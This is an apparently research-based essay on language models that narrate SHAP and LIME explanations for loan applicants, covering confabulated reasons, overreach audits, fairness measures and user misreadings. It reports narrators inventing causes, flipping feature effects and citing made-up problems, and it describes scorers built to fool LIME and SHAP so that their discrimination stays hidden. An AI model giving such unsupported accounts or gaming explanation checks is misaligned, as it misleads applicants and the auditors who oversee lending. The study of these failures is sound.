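An experiment could measure how often a language model correctly predicts the effect of changing an input. Researchers would take many scorers that lenders use, give the model the explanations and the known facts about each scorer, and ask what would happen if a single feature changed. They would check its answers against real runs and compare its accuracy with that of always giving the most common answer. They should also test it without the attribution, to find out whether the attribution contributes anything beyond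 general knowledge of lending. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the model would need to be right more than 80% of the time to do more good than harm. Meeting that standard would matter most to people whose lender won't let the model run the scorer, since everyone else can get the actual result.

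## Why a feature mattered

A bank could run its scorer at every income from 20 to 100 thousand, and the applicant could still ask why income mattered, because the runs would show how the scorer responds to each income but not why it responds that way.

### Four questions in one

An applicant who has been told that income contributed −10 and still asks "why did my income matter?" probably wants information that this number doesn't contain.

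They may be asking how the scorer computes with income. One bank's scorer might give a fixed number of points for each income band, while another's compares income with the size of the loan. Both could give this applicant −10 for income and, if the applicant asked for an ordinary sum, 0 for the loan amount. But borrowing less would raise the score only at the second bank. The scorer's formula would show which method it uses, and so would runs that change income and loan amount together.

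A large neural network has no short formula to read, and the results of experiments on its internals are easy to overstate. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) examines 186 claims from 50 papers about the insides of models and finds that their wording often implied a stronger causal claim than the method could support.

The applicant may also want to know what pattern in the training data led the scorer to use income. The bank's records might show that borrowers with low incomes missed more payments, but that would only prove that the scorer could have learned this pattern. Perhaps most of those missed payments came from one year when a large local employer closed. Retraining the scorer without that year's loans would show whether the penalty for low incomes depends on them.

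Or the question may be about why people with higher incomes are more likely to repay in the real world. They may have more money left over each month. But a low income may also be a sign of insecure work, and people may miss payments because they lose their jobs. The scorer could use income in the same way in both cases, because it relies only on the correlation. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to study borrowers, for example by lowering the monthly payments of a random group. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists causal misreadings of attributions that have appeared in published papers, such as concluding that a feature with a larger attribution matters more for the real-world outcome. According to the paper, any causal reading needs a separate, explicit causal model.

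Finally, the applicant may be asking why the designers made income an input to the scorer at all. They may have followed a regulation or the bank's lending policy, or used whatever was already on the application form. Finding out requires asking the designers or reading their documents.

The table gives a supported reply and a confabulated reply to each question. For the supported replies, the bank has given the narrator the evidence it needs. The narrator can write the confabulated ones from only the −10 and a general knowledge of lending.

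| What the applicant wants to know | Supported reply | Confabulated reply |
|---|---|---|
| How does the scorer compute with income? | "The scorer gives 5 points for an income between 25 and 35 thousand, whatever else is in the application. The average applicant gets 15." | "The scorer worked out what you would have left after your bills and found it too little." |
| What in the training data taught it that? | "In the bank's past loans, borrowers with incomes like yours missed payments twice as often as others. The bank retrained the scorer without the loans from its worst year, and income still lowered scores like yours." | "The scorer learned from thousands of past loans that people on your income tend to fall behind." |
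| What makes income predictive? | "The bank lowered the monthly payments of a random group of borrowers, and fewer of them fell behind. Having money to spare each month therefore seems to matter." | "Your income lowered your score because it leaves you too little each month for repayments." |
| Why did the designers include it? | "According to the design document, the bank's lending policy requires an income check." | "The designers chose income because it is the most objective measure of ability to repay." |

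In a real credit model, these questions can have different answers. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* trains its main model on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications, which records whether each applicant had defaulted before. A past default is one of the strongest signs of risk in a simple logistic regression trained on the same data, but it ranks sixteenth of 17 inputs by average SHAP value in the main model. The paper's explanation is that the lender's own loan grade already reflects past defaults, so the main model gets that information from the grade.

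A borrower with a past default might therefore be told that the default made almost no difference. That is true of how the model computes the score, but the default may well have lowered the grade, which in turn lowered the score. The attribution alone would not show this.

### Reasons that a SHAP table can't confirm

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues use the term "assumptions" for the reasons that a narrator adds to a model explanation. Their example is a model that predicts whether a football team will win a man-of-the-match award. A narrator might write that a team's many fouls lowered its chances because people generally don't appreciate aggressive play. A reader can check the number of fouls, the direction of their effect and their rank among the features against the SHAP table, but not the reason given after "because". They therefore count the number, direction and rank under faithfulness,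 and the reason under plausibility, meaning how convincing the explanation is to its reader.

This division is reasonable because a faithfulness score compares a narrative with a known truth, and the table does not record why a feature mattered. If every added reason counted as an error, a harmless remark about aggressive play would count as much as a reversed sign, although only the reversed sign contradicts the evidence.

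The division also allows automatic checking. GPT-4o extracts each feature's value, sign and rank from the narrative, and ordinary software compares them with the table. In a validation test, this caught all 60 narratives generated from scrambled SHAP values and wrongly flagged 1 of 53 correct ones.

The objection to this measure is that it doesn't score the claim that a given reason explains the model's prediction. "People don't appreciate aggressive play" is a claim about football, but the narrator used it to explain why this model lowered this team's chances. The extraction step keeps the general claim and drops its link to the model, which is the part that most needs evidence. A narrative can therefore score as perfectly faithful even if the reason given for every feature is invented.

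*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) describes a system that rewrites narratives until they match the SHAP table. One narrative that the paper presents as an improvement attributes a team's 22 fouls to "poor discipline", hedged only with "likely". That explanation would have counted as an error in the SimXAI tests, where a faithful reply could contain only what the tool had returned.

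Plausibility has also proved hard to measure. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried perplexity, which measures how unexpected a sentence is to a language model:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\Bigr)^{-1/N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of words or word pieces in the sentence, and $p_i$ is the probability that the language model assigns to piece $i$ given the earlier ones. If every piece has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. The hope was that unreasonable assumptions would have a higher perplexity. For example, "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy".

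The measure worked when the researchers rewrote 47 assumptions by hand to make them less reasonable. Perplexity rose for 42 of them. It failed on a more realistic test, in which the researchers reversed the signs and the ranking in the SHAP tables, so that a narrator might have to explain why scoring goals hurts a team. The perplexity of the resulting assumptions fell for two of the four narrators and showed no clear change for the other two. The narrators had apparently found plausible-sounding reasons for the reversed effects. He and Martens also got uninformative results from perplexity and dropped it.

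When a scorer has learned something strange, the true reason will sound strange too, so even a perfect measure of plausibility would rate it low. It makes sense to keep added reasons apart from reversed signs, but added reasons also need their own score, which should depend on whether the narrator had evidence for the reason or marked it as general knowledge.

### When a reason changes the facts

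Scoring facts and reasons separately can also hide how much one affects the other. In the test with reversed signs, the narrators often changed an odd fact instead of justifying it. Between 15% and 31% of the signs in their narratives matched the original table rather than the reversed one they had received, compared with about 4% expected from the usual error rate.

The same thing happens with genuine SHAP values. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* tests five language models that explain decisions such as a refused loan or a denied promotion. In 86% of the errors about direction, the model presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the decision against them. The two small models did this with between 51% and 59% of the helpful features, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

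In one dataset, having one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favor. GPT-4o-mini's explanations treated it as counting against the employee in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that more experience goes with stability and commitment. When all the main features favored a student but the decision still went against them, explanations from two of the models included made-up problems. For example, they cited past challenges for students who had never failed a class.

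GPT-4o-mini also told some students that poor health had affected the result. The designers had kept health out of the predictive model, and the prompt included this fact. A narrator can therefore give a wrong answer about a design decision even when its prompt contains the correct one.

Stronger models and repeated revision reduce factual errors. In the simplest system that He and Martens tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut narratives with a mismatch from 30 in 100 to 3. But when they added an agent to make the text more coherent, 28 narratives still had a mismatch, compared with 9 in the same system without that agent. The added agent mostly disrupted the order of the features, and it could also suggest reversing an effect to fit common sense.

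None of these scores measures the reasons themselves, so we can't tell from Claude Sonnet 4.6's 3% error rate how often the model adds unsupported reasons.

### An audit of causal stories

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, measured unsupported reasons directly, though in a different field. They used phone and wearable data from three studies of American college students (StudentLife, GLOBEM and CollegeExperience) and picked 829 days on which a student's activity, sleep or mood was well below that student's own recent average. Language models then had to explain what may have contributed to each unusual day, even though data that show a student slept badly seldom show why.

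Each model explained each day six times, once for each combination of two prompts and three amounts of evidence. The open prompt set few limits beyond mild reminders to separate observations from interpretations. The bounded prompt told the model to use only the listed evidence, propose no cause that it couldn't trace to the data, and acknowledge gaps. The smallest amount of evidence covered activity, sleep and mood over three days. The next added signals such as phone use and conversations, and the largest added context such as deadlines, location or the academic calendar. The three models produced 14,922 explanations in total.

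Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged each explanation on 16 yes-or-no questions about five kinds of overreach, meaning claims that go beyond the evidence. The table shows the average share of "yes" answers under the open prompt, as a range across the three datasets.

| Kind of overreach | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Causal attribution | Naming a cause that the data don't support | 0.295 to 0.394 |
| Confidence | Presenting speculation as likely or established | 0.232 to 0.263 |
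| Diagnosis | Inferring burnout or anxiety | 0.167 to 0.220 |
| Missing context | Treating missing data as a sign that nothing happened | 0.017 to 0.035 |
| Timing | Blaming a later event for an earlier one | Almost 0 |

The models usually described the unusual day correctly and then added a cause, such as stress or fatigue. A plausible explanation can also hide a data error. In one case, the record gave a student 25.67 hours of sleep in a day and flagged this as unusually little. GPT-5-nano described the value as anomalous, then offered possible explanations for it.

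The overall score is the share of all 16 questions answered "yes". Each cell below shows the figure for the open prompt first and the figure for the bounded prompt second.

| Language model | StudentLife | GLOBEM | CollegeExperience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.121 → 0.066 | 0.054 → 0.042 | 0.090 → 0.060 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.170 → 0.148 | 0.155 → 0.127 | 0.137 → 0.128 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.214 → 0.080 | 0.207 → 0.080 | 0.200 → 0.082 |
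| All three | 0.168 → 0.098 | 0.139 → 0.083 | 0.142 → 0.090 |

These scores look low partly because seven of the 16 questions concern timing and missing context, where the models rarely went wrong. Explanations averaged between two and three problems under the open prompt and about one and a half under the bounded one. The bounded prompt helped GPT-5-nano a lot and Qwen only a little. The bounded prompt was better at removing causes and diagnoses than at making the models sound less certain.

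More evidence didn't reliably help. Under the open prompt, the average score hardly changed with more evidence in StudentLife but fell in the other two datasets. Much of that fall came from Llama, whose score dropped from about 0.13 with the least evidence to 0.016 with the most. Zhu and colleagues describe Llama as more conservative, and a model this small may simply restate a long record. GPT-5-nano's score was slightly higher with the most evidence than with the least in all three datasets and under both prompts. A model can build a story around a deadline in the calendar even though the deadline doesn't show that the student was stressed.

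Two features of the audit make the exact scores uncertain. In the human check, two of the researchers agreed with each other in 75 of 100 cases on whether an explanation overreached at all, but they were not compared with the AI judge. A labelled hypothesis could also count as overreach, because Zhu and colleagues argue that "may suggest stress" still goes too far when nothing in the data points to stress. The comparison between prompts is more reliable than the scores, because the same judge applied the same questions to both.

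### From sensor data to attributions

Like these models, a narrator of attributions has accurate numbers, a question about causes, and a stock of familiar reasons from its training. A loan applicant's low income suggests a story about monthly budgets, much as a night of poor sleep suggests one about stress. More context could make the problem worse here too. If the bank also provided the applicant's job history, the narrator would have more material for a story about why income mattered, but no more evidence about the scorer.

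The two cases also differ. An attribution supports one kind of answer to "why", so the narrator can reply truthfully without inventing a cause, whereas the sensor data often support no explanation. But the word "contribution" already sounds causal, which may make the narrator more likely to add a reason and the applicant more likely to accept it. The audit's prompts also asked for possible causes, which encouraged some of the overreach. A bank could instead tell its narrator that "the explanation doesn't show why" is an acceptable answer.

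The behavior of stronger models is harder to predict. All three models in the audit are small or mid-sized, and Zhu and colleagues warn against reading their results as a ranking. GPT-5-nano overreached most under the open prompt and improved most under the bounded one. A larger model might likewise produce richer stories by default and follow a clear instruction better, but three models from different companies can't establish a trend. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made few errors on signs, which is an encouraging indication that it follows the evidence it receives. Applying the audit's questions about causes to narratives from such a model would be an inexpensive next step.

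### A credit narrator with four contributions

The audit in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* is closer to the loan applicant's case. Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model from 2023, writes the narratives. For each applicant, it receives the four largest feature contributions, calculated by combining SHAP and LIME, along with the full application and short lists of the features that matter most to the predictive model overall. Its input can therefore include an applicant's age but no contribution for age.

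If someone asks why their age mattered, the narrator has a value and some general beliefs about young borrowers, but no evidence about the model. Those beliefs may be wrong about whether a feature raises or lowers the estimated risk. Across 100 applicants, income raised the estimated risk for about half and lowered it for the other half, partly because its effect depended on the size of the loan.

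In a case the paper follows in detail, a 34-year-old with an income of \$92,000 asked to borrow \$92,000 for a business venture, and the model predicted a 94% chance of default. The narrator attributed this prediction to the applicant's age, income, housing and business plan. In the combined attributions, housing did raise the risk, but the other three lowered it, and age wasn't among the four contributions the narrator had received. The narrator never mentioned the loan amount, whose contribution of +0.33 was nearly three times the next largest.

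The paper makes clear that one narrative from a small, old model can't show how often this happens. The narrative does show that instructing a model to explain the given factors isn't enough, even with the direction of each contribution listed in the prompt.

The paper proposes three automatic checks on the finished text. Every feature the narrator names must be among those it received, each direction must match, and the largest contribution must appear. These checks would have blocked this narrative, but they would still pass "the loan amount raised your risk because large loans are harder to repay", where the feature and direction are right but the reason comes from general knowledge. To catch that, a checker would have to find each "because" and require a source for it. If the narrator can't cite the model's formula, its training data, a study of borrowers or a design document, it should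 present the reason as general knowledge or leave it out.

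## Whether the model is fair

Suppose the bank's design document shows that the scorer does not use applicants' sex. If an applicant asks whether the model is fair, the narrator could cite the document and add that the SHAP value for sex is zero. Both statements would be true, but the scorer could still approve men twice as often as women.

### A scorer that ignores sex

In an invented example, 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women would repay. The scoring model doesn't use sex as an input, but it rewards an unbroken work history, which fewer of the women have because more took time off to raise children. It approves 60 men, of whom 45 would repay, and 30 women, of whom 24 would repay.

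| Measure | Men | Women | What the bank must know, besides each applicant's sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants who get approval | 60% | 30% | Its own decisions |
| Share of creditworthy applicants who get approval | 90% | 80% | Who would repay, including people it refused |
| Share of approved applicants who are creditworthy | 75% | 80% | Which borrowers repaid |
| Share of decisions that are correct | 80% | 88% | Who would repay, including people it refused |
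| Share of refused applicants who are creditworthy | 12.5% | 8.6% | Who would repay, including people it refused |

*You Shouldn't Trust Me* (Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) defines three common standards of fairness. Demographic parity requires equal figures for men and women in the first row, equal opportunity in the second, and equal accuracy in the fourth. Men have a 30-point advantage by demographic parity and a 10-point advantage by equal opportunity. By equal accuracy, women have the advantage, because the scorer makes fewer mistakes about them.

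The third row can be read in two ways. The bank could point out that the women it approves repay at least as reliably as the men. A critic could reply that women seem to need a safer application than men to get a loan. The last row covers refused applicants, who are the most likely to complain. Among them, men are more likely than women to have been good borrowers.

Even a scorer that made no mistakes wouldn't remove the conflict. It would approve all 50 creditworthy men, all 30 creditworthy women and nobody else. That would satisfy equal opportunity and equal accuracy, but the approval rates would still differ by 20 points. To close that gap, the bank would have to refuse people who would repay or approve people who wouldn't. Dimanov and colleagues note that a model typically can't meet many fairness standards at once.

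A single applicant's explanation contains none of these percentages. A refused woman might be one of the 6 creditworthy women the scorer turned down or one of the 64 it refused correctly, and her attribution doesn't show which. With all 200 attributions and everyone's sex, the bank could calculate the first row, because each attribution adds up to the difference between that applicant's prediction and the average. It can only estimate the other rows, because they also require repayment records and the bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

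Some fairness standards compare individuals instead of groups. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) describes a common test that changes only a protected trait, such as sex or race, and checks whether the decision changes. A narrator with access to the scorer could run this test for any applicant whose form includes their sex. The scorer in the example would pass 200 times out of 200, because the test doesn't change the work history. Deck and colleagues object that such tests ignore the links between a protected trait and other features.

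The zero attribution also depends on the version of SHAP. Common versions treat features as independent, so a feature that the scorer ignores gets exactly zero. A version that takes account of how features go together in real applicants may give a different answer. Suppose the work history alone settles the decision. The overall approval rate is 45%, so learning first that an applicant is a woman lowers her expected chance from 45% to 30%. Learning it after the work history changes nothing. The SHAP value for her sex is the average over the two orders:

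$$\tfrac{1}{2}(30\% - 45\%) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = -7.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

This number reflects the gap in approvals, but if a narrator reported it as "your sex lowered your chances by 7.5 points", the applicant would think that the scorer uses sex.

### How explanations can hide discrimination

Nobody in this example tried to conceal anything, but a lender could deliberately build a model whose discrimination LIME and SHAP might miss. Both methods learn about a model by creating artificial variations of a case and checking how the output changes. Many of these variations don't resemble real cases, so a model can learn to recognize them. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that judged real cases only by race or gender but switched to a harmless feature for the artificial ones. They did this with data on criminal defendants, violent crime in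 American communities, and German loan applicants. The explanations made these models look innocuous.

Dimanov and colleagues retrained ordinary neural networks so that small changes in a protected trait hardly affected the output. In one test, the network predicted whether people earned more than \$50,000. Before retraining, SHAP ranked gender among the five most important features for about 3,800 people, and afterwards for almost nobody. The trick also worked on five other explanation methods, including LIME.

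The retraining lowered accuracy on new cases by 2 to 6 percentage points and changed between 7% and 19% of the predictions, which someone with test data could notice. Some models treated groups less equally afterwards and others more equally, so a falling attribution for gender did not show whether the model had become fairer.

A lender can also change the explanation without changing the model. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) changed only how they presented the data to SHAP. For one person in American census data, age was the most important feature when entered in years, but only the fifth most important when grouped into 12 ranges. In other cases, age moved by as many as 20 places. Merging White people with either Black or Asian people into one category could reduce the importance of race to nearly zero. An analyst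 might group ages or merge small categories for innocent reasons, so the explanation can mislead even when nobody intends it to.

The applicant can't easily detect any of this. Deck and colleagues cite a proof that a person who receives a single explanation from a remote system can't tell whether it is untruthful. They also cite an experiment suggesting that companies have an incentive to choose the kind of explanation least likely to expose unfair treatment. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), explanation methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs can't reliably certify that the model is fair. A narrator doesn't protect the applicant, because it receives the attribution after the lender has made all these choices. It could accurately report the tool's output as "your age made little difference" and still be wrong about the scorer.

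### Attributions as a reason to run a test

Attributions can still help in assessing fairness. They can show how a model produced its approval rates, which a table of the rates doesn't show. If SHAP gives a large value to race or age, the model may be using that feature, which Hwang and colleagues note can be illegal. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) describes a study of models that predicted whether young offenders would commit another crime. LIME showed that the models relied largely on static variables, which a young person can't change, when these were available. According to the review, LIME revealed the bias and so made it possible to try remedies.

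An attribution can also draw attention to a feature that stands in for a protected trait. If work history has a large negative attribution for many refused applicants, an analyst might ask who tends to have gaps in it, and then compare approval rates for men and women. The attribution is useful for raising the question, but the analyst needs the comparison to answer it.

Deck and colleagues examined 175 articles on explanations and fairness and found that some treated low importance for a protected trait as a guarantee of demographic parity. They argue that low importance is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal treatment of groups. The loan example shows why it isn't sufficient. It isn't necessary either, because a model may need to know someone's group to treat them fairly. Deck and colleagues give the example of college admissions tests, which students with more money can prepare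 for and retake. The same score can then mean different things for different groups, and a model that takes this into account may make fairer decisions than one that doesn't.

A large attribution for sex is therefore a good reason to test whether the model is fair, but the test is still worth running when the attribution is zero. *Revealing Unfair Models by Mining Interpretable Evidence* (2022) argues that existing explanation methods show why and how a model makes a prediction but ignore whether the prediction is fair. Its own method tests fairness directly. It starts by assuming that the model is fair, then searches the data for the strongest evidence against this, which is the group that fares worst and the attributes that define it. A search through hundreds of groups will find a few large gaps by chance, so an auditor should check the result on new applicants before reporting it.

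### How highlighted words affect people's judgement

People react to the features an explanation highlights. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 lay people to decide whether each of 14 short biographies belonged to a professor or a teacher, with a recommendation from an AI system. One group saw highlights on job-related words such as "faculty" or "phd", another saw them on words associated with gender, such as pronouns and "husband", and a third saw none. The highlights came from two real models that had different vocabularies but made identical recommendations for all 14 biographies and were right about eight.

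Participants who saw job-related words rated the AI system's fairness 3.53 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.54 for those who saw gendered words. Both groups saw the same recommendations, which wrongly labelled three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors, so the recommendations can't account for the difference. The ratings weren't unreasonable, because the questions asked mainly about the system's procedures and one model did rely on gendered words. But ratings that were correct about how each model worked could still be a poor guide to whether its results were fair.

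Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI system when they saw gendered words highlighted. Their suspicion didn't help them find mistakes. Their accuracy was 58.0%, compared with 56.9% with job-related words highlighted and 59.5% with no highlights, and these differences were not statistically significant.

The overrides changed how mistakes were divided between women and men. With no highlights, participants mistook 41.3% of the women professors for teachers, but only 21.9% of the men. Highlighting gendered words cut the gap from about 19 points to 9.7, because participants classified more women as professors, whether or not they were professors. Highlighting job-related words widened the gap. An explanation can therefore make decisions more or less equal between groups without helping people tell right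 recommendations from wrong ones.

Schoeffer and colleagues deliberately included many stereotyped mistakes, so the effect may be smaller with a more accurate system. Their participants were also making decisions about other people. A loan applicant can't override the scorer but can complain, and a list of sensible-looking features might persuade someone with good grounds for a complaint to drop it.

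### Three replies to "Is the model fair?"

Each view of the narrator's job leads to a different reply to a woman the bank has refused:

| View | Reply |
|---|---|
| Answer from general knowledge | "Yes. The scorer doesn't use your sex, so it treats men and women equally." |
| Decline and state the limit | "I can't tell from this explanation, which covers only your application. To find out, the bank would have to compare its decisions for many men and women, and people disagree about which comparison matters most." |
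| Run a further analysis | "Last year the bank approved 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. Of those borrowers, 75% of the men and 80% of the women repaid. The bank doesn't know how many of the people it refused would have repaid." |

The first reply starts with a fact, but its answer is confabulated because the narrator has no evidence about how the scorer treats men and women as groups. A cautious defender of letting the narrator use general knowledge would limit that use to explaining what people mean by fairness. That would help, since few applicants know that there are several measures of fairness or that they can conflict.

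Declining to answer is right if the narrator has only the explanation. It is less defensible if the bank has the records but hasn't connected them to the narrator, because the applicant then doesn't learn about a 30-point gap that the bank could calculate in seconds.

The third reply gives the applicant evidence to take to the bank or a regulator. It doesn't contain the word "fair", and it makes clear which evidence is missing. A narrator with only the functions in *SimXAI* couldn't produce this reply, because none of them compares groups.

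Little direct evidence exists on how language models respond when someone asks whether another model is fair. A test could use two scorers that give an applicant the same attribution, one with equal approval rates for men and women and the other with a 30-point gap. Without access to group records, a narrator should decline to say whether either scorer is fair. With access, it should report different results for the two. A narrator that called both fair because sex had an attribution of zero would fail both parts of the test.

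### What a fairness tool should return

Language models can already run fairness tests if someone supplies the data. *FairAgent* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for developers who want to train a fair model without specialist knowledge. The developer uploads a dataset, and a language model suggests which traits are sensitive, what the trained model should predict, and which fairness measure to use. The developer can accept or change each suggestion. The system then trains an ordinary model, measures its demographic parity or equalized odds, and trains a second model that keeps the gap between groups below a chosen limit. Equalized odds extends equal opportunity by also comparing approval rates among people who would not repay. In the loan example, the scorer approves 30% of the men in that group and about 9% of the women.

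With a limit of 5 percentage points and a tolerance of 1, all the models that Dai and colleagues trained for their main comparison ended with a gap below 6 points. The choice of language model affected accuracy in one case. Under one training method, a model that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam was 72.5% accurate when Gemini 2.0 ran the system and about 90% accurate with each of four other language models. The experiments did not test whether the language models suggested sensible traits or measures, although a developer without specialist knowledge depends on them most at that step.

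A narrator for loan applicants could use a much simpler tool, because it only has to measure a gap, not remove one. It doesn't need access to the scorer's internals either. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes how an auditor can estimate demographic parity from a model's outputs for two groups. The tool should return enough for the narrator to say exactly what the result covers:

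| Part of the output | In the loan example |
|---|---|
| Measure | Share of all applicants who get approval |
| Groups | Men and women, as recorded on the application form |
| Sample | All 100 men and 100 women who applied last year |
| Result for each group | 60% and 30% |
| Gap, with its uncertainty | 30 points, with a likely range of 17 to 43 |
| Missing data | Repayment is unknown for the 110 people refused |
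| Limit for an acceptable gap | 5 points, set by the bank |

The uncertainty matters because small groups can differ by chance. If $p_m$ and $p_w$ are the rates for men and women, and $n_m$ and $n_w$ are the numbers of people behind them, an approximate 95% range for the gap is

$$(p_m - p_w) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_m(1-p_m)}{n_m} + \frac{p_w(1-p_w)}{n_w}}$$

For the approval rates, this gives a range of 17 to 43 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. The gap among creditworthy applicants is 10 points, but it is based on only 50 men and 30 women. Its range is from 7 points in women's favor to 27 points in men's, so we can't tell from these records whether a lasting difference exists. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the range would be 5 to 15 points in men's favor.

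A narrator shouldn't report an uncertain result as "there is no difference." *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) audited decisions by language models and found no differences between demographic groups at the sensitivity it could achieve. It similarly cautions against reading this as a certificate of fairness, because smaller differences could exist and the verdicts changed with the wording and position of the material. If the predictive model is itself a language model, the tool should therefore also return the exact wording of the test and the results for several other wordings.

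The narrator could also misstate these numbers when it puts them into words. A fixed template would avoid this, as in the healthcare system that Barbu and colleagues tested. The narrator could still explain what the measure means, since that doesn't require the numbers.

### The part that no tool can settle

The limit in the last row of the table is a choice. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* counts a model as fair if its gap is within a tolerance set by whoever commissions the audit. If the bank allows 10 points, the scorer passes on equal opportunity but fails on demographic parity by 20 points. A bank that chooses both the measure and the limit after seeing the results can probably find a combination that the scorer passes. The narrator should therefore report several measures together and state who set the limit and when.

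Choosing a measure also means taking a position on why the groups differ. Deck and colleagues point out that people who consider a model fair as long as it ignores protected traits assume that group differences come from personal choices rather than injustice. In the loan example, some people would accept a penalty for career breaks if breaks predict missed payments. Others would object that the bank is penalizing women for raising children. More data could show how well career breaks predict missed payments, but not who should bear the cost.

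An applicant who asks "Is the model fair?" after a refusal may want to know whether a person at the bank will look at the application again, rather than anything about statistics. Deck and colleagues cite a list of six components of a fair procedure, one of which is that people can get wrong decisions corrected. The narrator can ask whether the applicant means this. If so, the answer depends on the bank's appeals process.

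## What people learn from each kind of answer

A true reply can leave an applicant with a false belief. Suppose the narrator correctly reports that income lowered the score by 10 points, and the applicant concludes that any raise would bring a higher score. That conclusion is wrong for model B, which gives a lower score at 40 thousand than at 30 thousand. Comparing the three views therefore also requires finding out what people believe and do after each kind of reply.

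### What clear explanations leave open

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024), Xuan, Small and colleagues tested whether people notice when an explanation leaves a question unanswered. They showed 200 people in the United Kingdom four explanations of models that predict the risk of a disease. One was a bar chart of how much the model relies on each feature overall. Another, called a decision surface, mapped how one person's prediction changes as two features vary. The others were a counterfactual and the model itself, which was a logistic regression for about half of the participants and a decision tree for the rest.

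Each explanation came with two statements, which people marked as true, false or "cannot infer". People could judge one statement from the explanation but not the other, so the right answer to the other was "cannot infer". For the bar chart, one such statement was that a higher body mass index and more insulin would raise the predicted risk. The chart showed how much these features affected the prediction, but not whether they raised or lowered it.

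On the settled statements, people were right 85% of the time with the decision surface, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. On the open statements, they did best with the counterfactual, at 39%, compared with the 33% they would have got by choosing among the three answers at random. People who wrongly thought they could infer an answer tended to be more confident than those who saw that they couldn't. This difference was significant for the bar chart and the model itself.

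Xuan and colleagues conclude that easier explanations are also more misleading, but the evidence is mixed. People understood the decision surface and the bar chart best, and did worse on the open statements for those two than on the counterfactual's. But they understood the model itself least, and did not do significantly better on its open statements than on the bar chart's. Each explanation had its own statements, so some may have been harder than others. There is stronger evidence that, with all four explanations, people were better at reading what was shown than at noticing what was missing.

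### How people fill the gaps

Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people for *Explanation Navigator*, and the interviews suggest where such wrong conclusions come from. The interviewees looked at the attribution, the counterfactual and the ICE curves for an applicant called Alex, one at a time. They answered the same four questions about each and explained their reasoning as they did so.

When an explanation contained the answer, the interviewees generally read it correctly. When it didn't, they rarely noticed, and made an assumption about how the explanation worked instead:

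| Explanation | What people assumed | People, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | A feature's contribution shows how changing the feature would change the score | 4 |
| Attribution | The contributions show which changes would reach the target | 3 |
| Counterfactual | The features it changes are the ones that mattered most | 7 |
| Counterfactual | If a feature has to go up, its current value must have lowered the score | 4 |
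| ICE curves | The size or shape of a curve shows how much the feature mattered | 9 |
| ICE curves | A feature's position on its curve shows whether it raised or lowered the score | 6 |
| ICE curves | Other applicants' curves follow the same trend | 9 |

All nine also added up the effects of changing several features, which can give the wrong total when features interact.

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations leaky. The term comes from "leaky abstractions" in software development, simplifications that work until the user needs a detail they hide. An explanation can be leaky for one question and not for another. The loan applicant can learn from the attribution that income lowered their score without knowing how the attribution was calculated. But to see why it doesn't show what would happen if their income were 40 thousand, they need to know that it compares their score with an average.

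Nine interviews can't show how common each assumption is. The interviewers also asked every question about every explanation, and a question like "which three features had the biggest impact?" suggests that there is an answer. But the 200 people in the earlier study had "cannot infer" as an option, and most still didn't choose it when it was correct.

### Why the right explanation wasn't enough

Supplying the missing information did not always correct these mistakes. The interviewees next saw all three explanations together on a dashboard that contained the answers to all four questions, but many kept relying on the explanation they liked best. One interviewee had ranked the features by their ICE curves and, when the attribution seemed to agree, took this as confirmation that the curves show importance. Another ignored the attribution, saying "it doesn't make sense to me what the decrease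 and increase are for."

The interviewees then talked to a chatbot that matched each question to a suitable explanation and ran it. This made the right information easier to get, but often didn't correct their misreadings. After reading about attributions, one interviewee still thought the features in a counterfactual were the important ones. Another was studying the attribution for Alex when the chatbot produced a ranking for all applicants, and couldn't see why the two differed. The chatbot gave further explanations but didn't say why the first one couldn't answer the question.

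A further analysis can give a correct answer that reinforces a misreading, which is a problem for the view that the narrator should simply run one. Suppose the loan applicant believes that −10 means "earn more and your score will rise", and asks what their score would be with an income of 40 thousand. If the bank uses model A, the narrator runs the scorer and reports a rise from 20 to 30. The reply is correct, but it seems to confirm the misreading, so the applicant may apply the same rule to another feature where it fails.

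### Correcting the misreading before answering

The researchers took their remedy from work on refutation texts, which state a misconception, explain why it is wrong and give the correct idea. According to the research they cite, this changes people's minds more effectively than the correct idea alone. Their system, also called the Explanation Navigator, keeps the original explanation on the screen and follows four steps. For an applicant who is looking at an attribution and asks "What if I earned 40?", they would go roughly like this:

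| Step | In the example |
|---|---|
| Identify what the person wants to know | The score for the same application with a different income |
| Check whether the explanation on the screen can show it | It can't |
| Disclose the relevant limit and the reason for it | "This chart compares you with an average applicant. It explains your current score, but not what would happen if your income changed." |
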